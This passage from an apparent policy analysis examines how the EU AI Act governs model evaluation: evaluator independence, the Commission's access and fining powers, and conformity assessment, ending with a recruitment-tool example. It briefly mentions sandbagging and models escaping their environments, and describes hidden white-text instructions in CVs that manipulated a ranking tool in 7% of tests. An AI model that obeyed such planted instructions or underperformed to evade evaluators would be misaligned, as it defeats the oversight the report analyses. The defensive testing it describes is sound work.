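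The AI Office has been working on this gap. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, invited experts to an online workshop on the independence and qualifications of external evaluators, planned for 15 July. Applicants needed experience in evaluating models for systemic risks or a good record of work on governing such evaluations. Members of the AI Office's Network of Evaluators, which grew out of workshops in December 2024 and April 2025, had a simpler application. The workshop did not cover the experts the Commission can appoint for its own evaluations.

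In the Action Plan, the European Commission promised to propose criteria for evaluators under the Code. Until such criteria apply, a provider has to explain its choice of evaluator using only the three qualifications.

#### Who pays

Normally the provider chooses and pays the evaluator, so an evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Working closely with the provider can also make it unclear whether a test is external or internal, as with the test of GPT-6 Astra that Irregular ran with OpenAI.

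METR avoids part of this problem because it is funded by donations. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, so losing a company's goodwill would harm it less than it would harm a small consultancy. But AI companies have given METR access to models and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest.

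Anthropic accepts that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, considers METR too close to Anthropic. He quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

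Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published the terms of the arrangement. METR's right to publish without a veto addresses some of his criticism, since METR could tell the public if Anthropic restricted its work. It does not address his point about authority, because METR can criticise a release but cannot stop it, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. The personal ties are also a problem, but any evaluator will have such ties for some time because so few people know how to test these models.

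#### Moving between laboratories and evaluators

The same shortage affects rules on previous employers, which are strict at other EU agencies. According to Uuk, the European Medicines Agency does not accept committee members or experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, and its restrictions also cover advisory roles. The European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare their interests over the past five years. Both agencies publish the declarations.

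Copying these rules immediately would exclude many of the best testers, who learned their trade at AI companies. Uuk's proposed compromise for Commission-appointed experts could also serve as a model for evaluators under the Code. Until August 2028, experts could have worked for a provider in the past but could have no current ties to one. After that, a conflict of interest within the previous 12 months would exclude them. A tie that ended 12 to 36 months earlier would count only if it was with the provider of the model under evaluation, and even then would not necessarily disqualify the expert.

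Under the later rules, an engineer who left OpenAI six months ago could not evaluate any company's model. After 18 months she could evaluate Anthropic's models freely, but the Commission would have to consider her past employment before letting her evaluate OpenAI's. Uuk also wants experts to wait 12 months before they take a job with a provider. That rule may be more useful, since an evaluator who hopes to join a company next year has more to gain from pleasing it than one who has already left.

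#### Security clearance and liability

The Code's three qualifications do not include a government security clearance. Requiring one would make sense for evaluators who handle classified information about threats, but vetting people does little to secure the computers they use. METR had two security incidents in 2026 that a clearance would not have prevented. Attackers stole an access key for public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

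Evaluators can reduce the damage from a breach by limiting what each person knows. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

Appendix 3.5 does not settle who pays if an evaluator leaks a model or overlooks a danger. The provider remains responsible to the AI Office for its own risk assessment and cannot pass that duty to the evaluator, but the two can divide the cost by contract. If a provider insisted that the evaluator cover all damage from a leak, most non-profits could not afford to sign. The provider might then claim the exception for companies that fail to find an evaluator. The promised criteria could prevent this by stating which contract terms are reasonable.

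### The planned EU evaluation capacity

The European Commission plans to support an EU evaluation capacity from 2027 to address a shortage of evaluators in Europe. The Commission says most of the leading organisations that evaluate models before release are outside the EU. Examples include METR in the United States and AISI in the United Kingdom. The Commission considers it urgent to have some of this expertise and the related infrastructure within the EU.

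The Commission plans to launch a dedicated call to set up the evaluation capacity. The organisation or organisations it selects must cover cybersecurity and should build on what member states are already learning about evaluation. The Commission thinks Europe has cybersecurity specialists good enough to lead in that field. The selected organisations would test models and safeguards and give early warnings about new risks, including in biotechnology.

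A European evaluator would let the AI Office rely less on evaluators that a foreign government could restrict. But the models would still come mainly from American companies, and the evaluator could do little before release if the provider or the US government refused to give it access to the model.

#### One evaluator for providers and the regulator

The capacity is meant to support the AI Office as well as help providers. A provider that used it would pass the capacity's report to the AI Office under Measure 7.4, as it would with any other external evaluator's report. Companies have favoured AISI partly because it has no regulatory power. The capacity would have none either, but companies may still hesitate to show unfinished models to a body whose stated purpose includes helping their regulator.

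The Action Plan does not explain whether evaluators who find a serious risk before release could warn the AI Office immediately or would have to wait for the company. Suppose the capacity tests the invented company's model in July and finds that it can attack many well-protected systems at once. The company wants time to add safeguards, and the Model Report is not due until release. A duty to warn would protect the public better, but some providers would choose a different evaluator to avoid it. Contracts should at least settle the question before testing starts.

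The AI Office's earlier tender for technical assistance includes one lot on cyber offence, and the contractor works for the AI Office. The planned EU evaluation capacity would instead work largely on models that providers submit to it. An organisation that did both could find itself advising the regulator on its own evaluation. The two roles already overlap somewhat, since METR evaluates models in cooperation with their developers and also provides technical assistance to the AI Office. The criteria for evaluators should therefore require organisations to disclose such work and to stay out of the AI Office's review of their reports.

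#### Money, bidders and size

The Action Plan describes the capacity but does not include a budget, a list of candidates, or a decision on whether providers would pay for each evaluation. Public funding would make the evaluators less dependent on fees, though a provider could still take its model to a more lenient evaluator.

The source of the money could also determine who may bid. The Digital Europe Programme, one of the EU's funds for digital technology, is a possible source, but the plan does not name it. The European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2025-2027* (2026) sets aside €448 million for its main part in 2027, to cover areas ranging from data spaces to digital skills. The programme is open to organisations from the EU and associated countries, which do not include the United Kingdom. Its cybersecurity topics and some of its AI topics also restrict organisations under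 non-European control on security grounds. Similar rules for the capacity would keep sensitive findings in Europe but could exclude many of the most experienced evaluators.

For a rough estimate of the capacity needed, suppose ten providers each release three models a year that need a full external evaluation, and half of them choose the European option. That makes 15 evaluations a year for cyber offence alone. A team that works on one evaluation at a time and takes four weeks for each can complete about 12 a year, before allowing for preparation and reports. Two teams would be enough if releases were spread evenly, but competing companies often release models within weeks of each other. Biology, manipulation and loss of control would require more teams with different skills.

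Hiring qualified staff may be harder than paying for them. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of that chapter say the market for such people is extremely tight. They credit AISI's success in recruiting from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to active headhunting, unusually high government pay and a fast hiring process. Their advice was for the AI Office, which will be looking for the same people as the evaluation capacity.

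## The Commission's own power to evaluate a model

The AI Office needs skilled testers because the AI Act allows it to evaluate a model itself, even if the provider and its external evaluators have already done so. The Act sets out steps that can lead from a warning by independent experts to a fine. The AI Office can skip some of these steps, but it cannot demand access to a model without a reason that the Act recognises.

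### Alerts and requests for information

A case can begin with the scientific panel, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts, give reasons and name a contact point at the provider. At least a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 of 60, must agree (rule reproduced in Springlex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025). This requirement protects companies from alerts based on one expert's hunch, but collecting the votes may take too long if a release is only days away.

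The Commission can act without an alert and is not obliged to act on one. Companies that build products on another company's model can report breaches of Articles 53 to 55 through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The AI Office also has a tool for whistleblowers. Uuk warned in April that a company that complains about its supplier could face worse access, higher prices or a terminated contract. The Commission promises confidentiality in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), but its procedural rules do not specifically protect a complainant's identity.

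The usual next step is a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask for the documents a provider must keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance. For example, it could ask the invented company for the logs of its 40 attack tests or the reasoning behind its 10% margin. In the request, the Commission must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information it wants, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request if it needs information for its own work.

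Before requesting information, access or measures, the AI Office may, but need not, hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, for instance about the provider's internal tests and safeguards.

### The two grounds for an evaluation

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether the provider is meeting its duties, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

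The AI Office can evaluate any general-purpose model for compliance, but it must first try to get the information in writing. It can investigate systemic risk only in the most capable models. Such an investigation requires neither an earlier request nor an alert, since the text introduces the alert with the words "in particular". CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, wanted the rules to make clear that access to a model is a last resort. That fairly describes a compliance evaluation, but the text does not support it for an investigation of systemic risk.

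Neither ground makes evaluation a routine step before release. The AI Office "may" evaluate a model, and each time it needs a reason specific to that model or its provider. The Commission also could not use Article 92 to obtain a model for cyber defence, so the EU has had to negotiate for access to models such as Mythos.

### What access the Commission can demand

The Act mentions access through application programming interfaces (APIs) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission set out the details in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which it adopted on 20 July 2026. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers began.

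To get access, the Commission must adopt a decision that specifies the technical means, tools, components and conditions, including a time limit. The decision must also state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and the fines for refusing. It may set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before the model responds) and throughput (how much text the model can process in a given time). These requirements can determine whether a test is possible. A cyber range run of 100 million tokens would take about 23 days at 50 tokens a second and 28 hours at 1,000.

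The decision can demand any of the following:

| Form of access | What an evaluator could use it for |
|---|---|
| API | Running hacking tests and trying to get around safeguards |
| Internal access | Using versions and tools that customers do not get |
| Source code | Checking how filters and monitoring work |
| Weights | Retraining the model to remove refusals, or examining its internal workings |
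| Hosting infrastructure | Checking how well the provider protects the model against theft |
| Inspecting and modifying the system's state | Changing what the model has in memory and observing whether it behaves differently |

The list is not exhaustive. Access can include everything the provider's own employees have, and more. The provider must also remove technical or other constraints that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation, so it could not limit API access to a few requests an hour.

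Industry groups had objected to much of this when the Commission consulted on a draft in March and April. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted to remove access to source code and weights from the draft. It argued that weights are a prime target for hostile states and criminals, and that other governments with weaker legal protections might demand the same access. It suggested testing through a controlled API or in a secure environment in the developer's custody. Uuk supported the wide powers because some risks cannot be found through an API alone.

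The Commission kept every form of access listed in the draft. An evaluator can measure most hacking abilities without a copy of the weights, as BSA argued, but one who suspects sandbagging may have to retrain the model or look inside it, which an ordinary API does not allow. The regulation does not require the weights to leave the provider's machines, so the Commission could often use the secure environment BSA proposed. In response to BSA's complaint that the draft did not link the extent of access to the purpose of the evaluation, the Commission now requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". BSA had asked for the stricter "necessary and proportionate".

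Uuk also wanted an explicit right to test models with and without their safeguards. The final text does not mention this, but access at the level of the provider's employees should normally include a version without safeguards, if the provider has one.

### How the Commission chooses its experts

The Commission can have independent experts carry out an evaluation on its behalf. Normally it publishes a call for expressions of interest. It can keep a standing list of suitable candidates and appoint experts from it without another selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire experts through public procurement.

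To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, any contracts with any provider during at least the previous 12 months, and whether it has appointed the expert before. None of these factors automatically excludes an expert. An expert who tested a model for its provider in the spring could therefore be eligible to test it again for the Commission in the autumn, which is hard to reconcile with a fresh look at the provider's evidence.

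Experts must declare their interests, stay independent throughout the appointment and maintain appropriate security. A provider can raise concerns about an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the criteria. CCIA Europe had wanted a formal right to object, since a provider may know of an expert's ties to a competitor. It also opposed appointments from the scientific panel. An expert who had voted for an alert could be testing whether that alert was justified, so it would be better for the Commission to choose someone else in that case.

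### Secrecy and logging

The Commission and its experts must protect business secrets. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, the Commission normally gives the provider redacted versions of the documents its findings rely on. Only the provider's named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the full file, and they may not share its contents with the provider.

How to keep an evaluation secret from the provider is more contentious. The Commission can require the provider to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Uuk welcomed this as protection against providers adapting a model to the tests.

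BSA and CCIA Europe both wanted the provision on switching off logs deleted, because providers use logs to detect misuse of the access. CCIA Europe added that switching them off could conflict with the provider's duty under Article 55 to keep the model secure. This objection is convincing where an expert has access to the weights. A good compromise would be to record security events, such as logins and the amount of data leaving the system, but not the content of the tests. BSA's proposal for a jointly agreed logging protocol would allow this, as would the final regulation, which permits the Commission to demand less than a complete shutdown of logging.

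The draft, which PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes at length, differs from the final regulation in several other respects:

| Subject | March 2026 draft | Requests in the consultation | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | "Disable and remove" | BSA and CCIA Europe: delete | "Disable" |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | CCIA Europe: at least four weeks | At least 21 days |
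| Experts' declarations of interest | Not required | Uuk: mandatory and public | Mandatory |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | CCIA Europe: only with significant new evidence | No "at any time", but the list of reasons is still open-ended |
| Oral hearing | None | BSA: a right to request one | None |

The Commission thus made concessions on procedure but kept almost all of its investigative power.

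### Measures, urgent orders and fines

If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can request mitigation under Article 93. For instance, it could ask the invented company to add filters or vet its customers more strictly. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". If the provider offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

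Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but it does not mention Article 55. If a provider has not evaluated its model properly, the Commission therefore cannot simply rely on Article 93 to order a better evaluation. It can fine the provider for the breach, or evaluate the model itself and then request mitigation if the results are serious enough.

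The implementing regulation also lets the Commission act faster, by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. The measures can include preventing a model "from being made available on the market".

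CCIA Europe considers this unlawful. It argues that the AI Act provides for interim measures only against AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot create powers missing from the law it implements. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only sets out how to do so in an emergency. But an "order" based on a provisional finding is stronger than the "request" in Article 93, so a court might well agree with CCIA Europe. CCIA Europe also complained that providers have no right to a hearing before such an order. A recital in the text reproduced by Springlex (2024) partly addresses this by extending the procedural rights in the EU's general product surveillance rules to model providers where needed.

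Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules for models, fails to answer a request for information properly, refuses access to the model or ignores a requested measure. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. In setting the fine, the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice.

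Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission has five years from the end of the breach to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

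These rules are better suited to punishing a provider than to stopping it quickly. The Act refers to periodic penalty payments, which normally grow with each day a company refuses to comply, but Uuk pointed out that it does not specify the grounds for them or their amounts. The final regulation did not specify them either. A provider that refused access two weeks before a launch could release its model before the Commission could fine it for refusing.

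### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

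That number overstates the AI Office's attention to security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the office had asked more than 30 companies about copyright, but only some developers of the most advanced models about security. She did not name these developers, and explained that others had already been in close dialogue with the Commission. The office asked the developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the scientific panel in October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

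The consequences of not answering are less clear. Euractiv reported that a company risks a fine for not responding only after the Commission sends a second request. EU competition law uses a similar two-step procedure, in which a company does not have to answer a "simple request" but must not answer it falsely. Article 101, however, makes no such distinction and covers any failure to comply with a request under Article 91. The Commission may have chosen the gentler procedure for its first use of the power.

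According to Stanciuc, as of 6 December the Commission had only requested information in the cases of OpenAI and Anthropic, and it had not announced an evaluation of any model under Article 92. An evaluation could be under way confidentially, because the Commission does not have to announce evaluations or publish their results. Uuk had asked for published summaries so that Parliament and the public could judge how well the AI Office was doing its work.

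### Staff and technical means

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), from the Czech site AI Founders, reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase the number to 160 by 2030, but it describes the 36 as the whole enforcement team. The difference matters because many of the people who enforce the Act may not be able to test a model.

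By a rough calculation, 36 people could not test every model and also do the unit's other work. Suppose the leading providers release 30 models a year, each model needs tests for the Code's four mandatory risks, and each test takes three people four weeks. The tests would take 1,440 person-weeks a year. At 44 working weeks each, 36 people can work 1,584. Testing would therefore take about nine-tenths of the unit's time, even if all its members were qualified testers, and would leave very little for reading Model Reports or investigating incidents.

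The AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as its Lead Scientific Adviser and can draw on the scientific panel. The European Commission has said that a call for tenders for technical assistance also included a separate lot on the safety and security of AI agents. Much less is public about the AI Office's equipment. When it tests a model through an API, the provider supplies most of the computing power. To run a large model from its weights, the AI Office would need powerful and very secure machines. The JRC's secure computers already run open-weight models, but they would need far stronger protection to hold the weights of a leading closed model.

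### Whether the Commission can evaluate a model before release

The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reported in August that the Commission can now "demand to evaluate models before regional release". The article describes American AI companies as facing demands for "pre-release review" from two governments. The Commission may be able to demand an evaluation before release in some cases, but the Act does not provide for general pre-release review.

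Some of the wording supports an evaluation before release. Article 92 does not limit evaluations to models that are already on the market, and providers must notify the Commission of models they have not finished training. The interim measures can also prevent a model from being made available, which would be hard to justify if the Commission could never examine an unreleased one.

Other provisions suggest that the Commission can evaluate a model only after it is placed on the market. According to the *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) by Osborne Clarke, the Act applies to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models, and the exemption for research and testing covers much of what happens before that. Article 92 is in a chapter on post-market monitoring and market surveillance. The wording on interim measures is weaker support for a pre-market power than it seems, because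 "making available" covers every supply of a model, including sales after its launch.

The Commission's case for access before release is strongest when a provider is about to release a new version of a model already on the EU market. If its guidelines treat both versions as one model, the Commission could demand access to the new version as part of a model that the Act clearly covers. Its case is weaker for the first model from a new training run. The provider could refuse access by arguing that it has not yet placed anything on the market, and the Court of Justice would have to decide whether a fine for refusing was lawful.

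Even with a clear right to test, the Commission would have little time before a launch. Suppose the invented company plans to launch on 31 August, and the AI Office sends it questions on 1 July. The company has three weeks to answer. The AI Office then needs two weeks to read the answers and consult the Board, the company gets one week to provide access, and the tests take four weeks. The tests would end on 9 September, nine days after the launch. If the AI Office relied on systemic risk and skipped the questions, it could finish on 19 August. In either case, the company could launch on schedule unless the Commission ordered or requested otherwise.

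### Restricting or recalling a model with public weights

The Commission's measures can work well when customers use a model through the provider's servers, because the provider could carry them out within hours by changing who can log in. A restriction might allow only vetted security firms to use the model. A withdrawal would stop the provider from supplying it to new customers, and a recall would require the provider to cut off existing ones. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, so their exact meaning for models is uncertain.

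If the weights are public, a restriction has almost no effect on people who have already downloaded them. The provider could withdraw the model by deleting its own upload and asking other websites to remove theirs, which would make the model harder for newcomers to find. A recall could be little more than a public request to delete every copy, which law-abiding companies might follow but criminal gangs would not.

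BSA also pointed out that an open-weight model may run on thousands of machines that its provider neither owns nor controls, so the provider cannot grant access to them. The AI Office can still test the model, because it can download the weights like anyone else. This makes an open-weight model easier to investigate than a closed one, but the AI Office can do much less about what it finds. National authorities could act against many products that contain the model, but not against someone who runs a private copy to attack a hospital.

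For open-weight models, the Commission's power to stop a release is therefore far more useful before the upload than after it, but that is also when its legal authority is most open to challenge.

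## Conformity assessment of AI systems, and why models are outside it

Conformity assessment is the EU's usual way of checking a product before sale, and manufacturers of lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices have long used it. The AI Act extends it to high-risk AI systems but not to general-purpose models. A company may therefore need a certificate from an outside body for software that sorts patients in an emergency department, but not for a model that can break into a hospital's network. General-purpose models are excluded because the procedure measures whether a product is fit for a stated purpose, and these models have no single purpose.

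### The requirements and the technical file

Article 6, which Osborne Clarke reproduces in its amended form, makes a system high-risk on either of two grounds. The first is that the system is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, or is itself a product, such as a diagnostic device, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. The second is that the system's use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A provider can avoid the Annex III classification if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but it must then document its reasoning and register the system. This exception never covers a system that profiles people.

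Articles 9 to 15 require the provider to manage risks, use suitable data, write technical documentation, build in logging, give users clear instructions and make human oversight possible. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its intended purpose, meaning the use for which the provider designs and sells it. Article 9(8) requires tests before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance. The provider therefore decides what counts as passing, as with the risk tiers in the Code of Practice.

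Under Article 15, a system must withstand attempts by outsiders to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must guard against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks that extract confidential information. The article does not name prompt injection, but hidden text in a CV that changes an applicant's ranking clearly falls under the general duty.

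The technical file must show that the system meets these requirements. Annex IV lists its contents, including the intended purpose, design choices, security measures, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must also describe any pre-trained components from other companies and how it used or modified them. It must keep the file for ten years after release.

### Internal control or a notified body

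Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, the provider assesses itself without any outside party. It verifies that its quality management system (its written procedures for design, testing, record-keeping and responsibility) meets Article 17. It then examines its technical file against the requirements, and checks that the development process and the plan for monitoring the product after sale match the file.

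Annex VII requires assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this work. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file, with full access to the training and test data where necessary. It may ask the provider for more evidence or tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate ones itself. It can also demand access to the trained model, including its parameters, but only after all other reasonable means have failed.

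If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which lasts up to five years for products and up to four for Annex III uses. If the system fails, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. After issuing a certificate, the notified body audits the provider periodically and may test the system again.

Article 43(2) prescribes internal control, without a notified body, for 22 of the 25 uses listed in Annex III, covering every area except biometrics. A company can therefore sell software that scores loan applicants, marks exams or helps officials decide asylum claims without an outsider examining it. The other three uses are remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. Even for these, a provider can choose internal control if it has fully applied harmonised standards, the European standards that bring a presumption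 of conformity. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to the 22 uses by delegated act, but must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

Most outside assessments will therefore concern products. The provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, and that procedure also covers the AI Act's requirements. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment if it applies harmonised standards. If the product contains a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer can do this only if it also applies standards or common specifications (technical rules the Commission adopts when standards are missing) that cover all the AI Act's requirements.

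### Declaration, CE marking and registration

After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the system meets the requirements and that the provider issues the declaration under its sole responsibility. The provider keeps that responsibility even if a notified body has issued a certificate.

The provider then adds the CE marking, which also appears on toys and chargers. Software can carry a digital version if users can easily find it. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the marking. If a recruitment tool has no such number, a buyer can conclude that only the company that made it has checked it.

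Providers of Annex III systems must also register themselves and their systems in an EU database before release. Each entry includes the system's intended purpose, a short description of how it works, the instructions for use and a copy of the declaration. Entries for police, migration and border systems go into a non-public section, and those for critical infrastructure systems go into national registers. The database therefore gives the public more information about a small firm's recruitment tool than the Code guarantees about a leading model.

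### How a member state notifies an assessment body

In conformity assessment, "notification" means that a member state tells the Commission and the other member states that it considers an organisation competent to assess certain AI systems. The word has a different meaning in Article 52, under which a company tells the Commission about a powerful model.

The organisation applies to the notifying authority of the country where it is established. It describes the assessments and types of system for which it claims competence, and attaches an accreditation certificate if it has one. If the authority is satisfied, it enters the notification in the Commission's electronic tool. The other member states and the Commission then have two weeks to object, or two months if the application relies on documents other than an accreditation certificate. If any of them objects, the Commission consults those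 involved and decides. An approved body receives an identification number and a place on a public list.

Notified bodies face much stricter conditions than external evaluators do under the Code. A notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else in the supply chain with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not help design or market high-risk systems, or offer consultancy that could compromise their judgement. It also needs liability insurance, unless the state assumes the liability.

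The Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) added a list of codes that define what each conformity assessment body may assess. One set refers to product laws, another to the three biometric uses and a third to the technology. A body assessing a medical device built on a language model would need code AIP 0111 for medical devices and AIH 0301 for generative AI. A further code covers emerging technologies, including AI agents. All the codes describe AI systems, so a member state has no code under which to designate a body for general-purpose models alone.

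Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can start assessing the AI inside them if the authorities have checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to a recital, this interim power lasts only 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the rules for AI in products apply. The article sets a deadline only for the application. If the recital prevails, a body that applies just before the deadline may have no power to assess AI while it waits for designation.

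### Model evaluation compared with conformity assessment

| | Model with systemic risk | High-risk system under internal control | High-risk system with a notified body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The model's capabilities, risks and safeguards | A finished system and its intended purpose | A finished system and its intended purpose |
| Legal basis | Article 55, with the Code for signatories | Article 43 and Annex VI | Article 43 with Annex VII or the product's own law |
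| Assessor | The provider, normally with external evaluators under the Code | The provider | The notified body |
| Timing | From development onwards, with a full assessment before release under the Code | Before sale or first use | Before sale or first use |
| Output | A Model Report to the AI Office under the Code | Technical file, declaration and CE marking | The same documents and a certificate |
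| Effect on market access | No approval needed, but the Commission can intervene | No approval needed, but no lawful sale without the declaration | No lawful sale without the certificate |
| After changes | New assessment if a change undermines the Model Report | New assessment after a substantial modification | The notified body reviews changes that could affect compliance |

AI models are outside conformity assessment, but this does not always mean they get less outside scrutiny than AI systems. A provider that follows the Code must normally have its model evaluated externally, while the maker of a recruitment tool does not need an outside assessment. However, an external evaluator cannot keep a model off the market by withholding approval, as a notified body can with a product.

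In footnote 20 of the Action Plan, the European Commission states that the planned EU evaluation capacity "will not be a conformity assessment body" and will only support compliance through its evaluations. Article 3(20) defines conformity assessment as a process for high-risk AI systems, whereas the capacity will test models for systemic risk. Its reports cannot earn a CE marking or block a release. The independence rules for notified bodies will not apply to it either, so it will be bound by similar rules only if the Commission writes them into its call.

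The footnote describes the capacity's role, and a testing company that is already a notified body could presumably still bid for the work. But if it earned fees from a model's developer, its independence would be doubtful when it later assessed a medical device built on that model, because the developer earns money from the device's sales.

The Act does not put models through conformity assessment, and the requirements would not suit them. A recruitment tool has to rank people fairly, while a triage tool must not miss emergencies, so the two need different data, thresholds and human supervisors. Nobody can choose these for a model that thousands of companies will use for different purposes. Systemic risk, in contrast, depends on what a model can do regardless of what its developer intended, because criminals will not follow the instructions for use.

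### Example: recruitment software built on another company's model

Suppose a small software firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool sends each CV to a general-purpose model through the developer's API, and the firm has trained no model of its own. Annex III covers tools that filter applications and evaluate candidates. Because the tool profiles people, the firm cannot use the exception for low-risk systems. As the tool's provider, the firm must carry out the conformity assessment, even though another company built the model, which is the tool's most important component.

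#### What the model's developer must pass on

Article 53(1)(b) requires the developer to give companies that build on its model enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the accepted uses, the format and maximum size of inputs, and information about the training data. These companies have no right to the Model Report. The AI Office can ask for the results of the model's evaluation, but Article 53 does not expressly require the developer to share them with these companies.

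The firm can obtain more by contract. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the firm needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The exemption for developers of open-source tools does not cover developers of open-source general-purpose models. This is odd for an open-weight model, because its developer may not know who has downloaded it.

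If the firm turns a finished chatbot into a recruitment tool instead of building one on a model, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the chatbot's original provider must help it with documents, information about known weaknesses and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers may not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system, and many AI companies will have good reason to put this in their terms.

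#### What the firm must test itself

The firm has to test the whole tool on applications like those its customers receive. It could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, to see whether the tool favours men or people with local surnames. It also has to check that recruiters can understand a ranking and overrule it.

For Article 15, suppose the firm decides in advance that hidden instructions may succeed in at most 1% of cases. It prepares 300 CVs, each with a different instruction in white text, and 21 of them (7%) reach the top of the ranking, far above the limit. The firm then adds a step that deletes any text a human reader could not see. When it repeats the test, none of the 300 instructions works, so it can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is now below about 1%. This result applies only to tricks like those it tried, and an applicant could still hide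 an instruction in an ordinary-looking sentence.

The developer's own evaluation would not have revealed the 7%, because it concerns systemic risks and the weakness came partly from how the firm passed CVs to the model. And a worrying result in the model's hacking tests would not make the rankings unfair. The firm solved its problem without changing the model.

The data requirements are harder to apply. Article 10 sets quality criteria for training, validation and testing data, but for systems developed without training a model it covers only the testing data. It is not clear from the article whether this exception applies to the firm, which trained nothing itself but uses a model that the developer trained on a huge collection of text. Holding the firm responsible only for its own test data seems more workable, since it could hardly vouch for trillions of words it has never seen.

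Under internal control, the firm's own staff would then review the file, sign the declaration, add the digital CE marking and register the tool.

#### When the developer updates the model

A few months later, the developer replaces the model behind its API with a newer version. Even if the Commission treats both versions as one model, the change may be a "substantial modification" of the firm's tool, which would require a new conformity assessment. Article 3(23) defines the term as an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

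The firm therefore needs either a contractual right to keep using a fixed version or a plan, included in its original assessment, for testing new ones. Without advance notice of updates, it could be selling a product that its technical file no longer describes.

### Example: a triage device in a hospital

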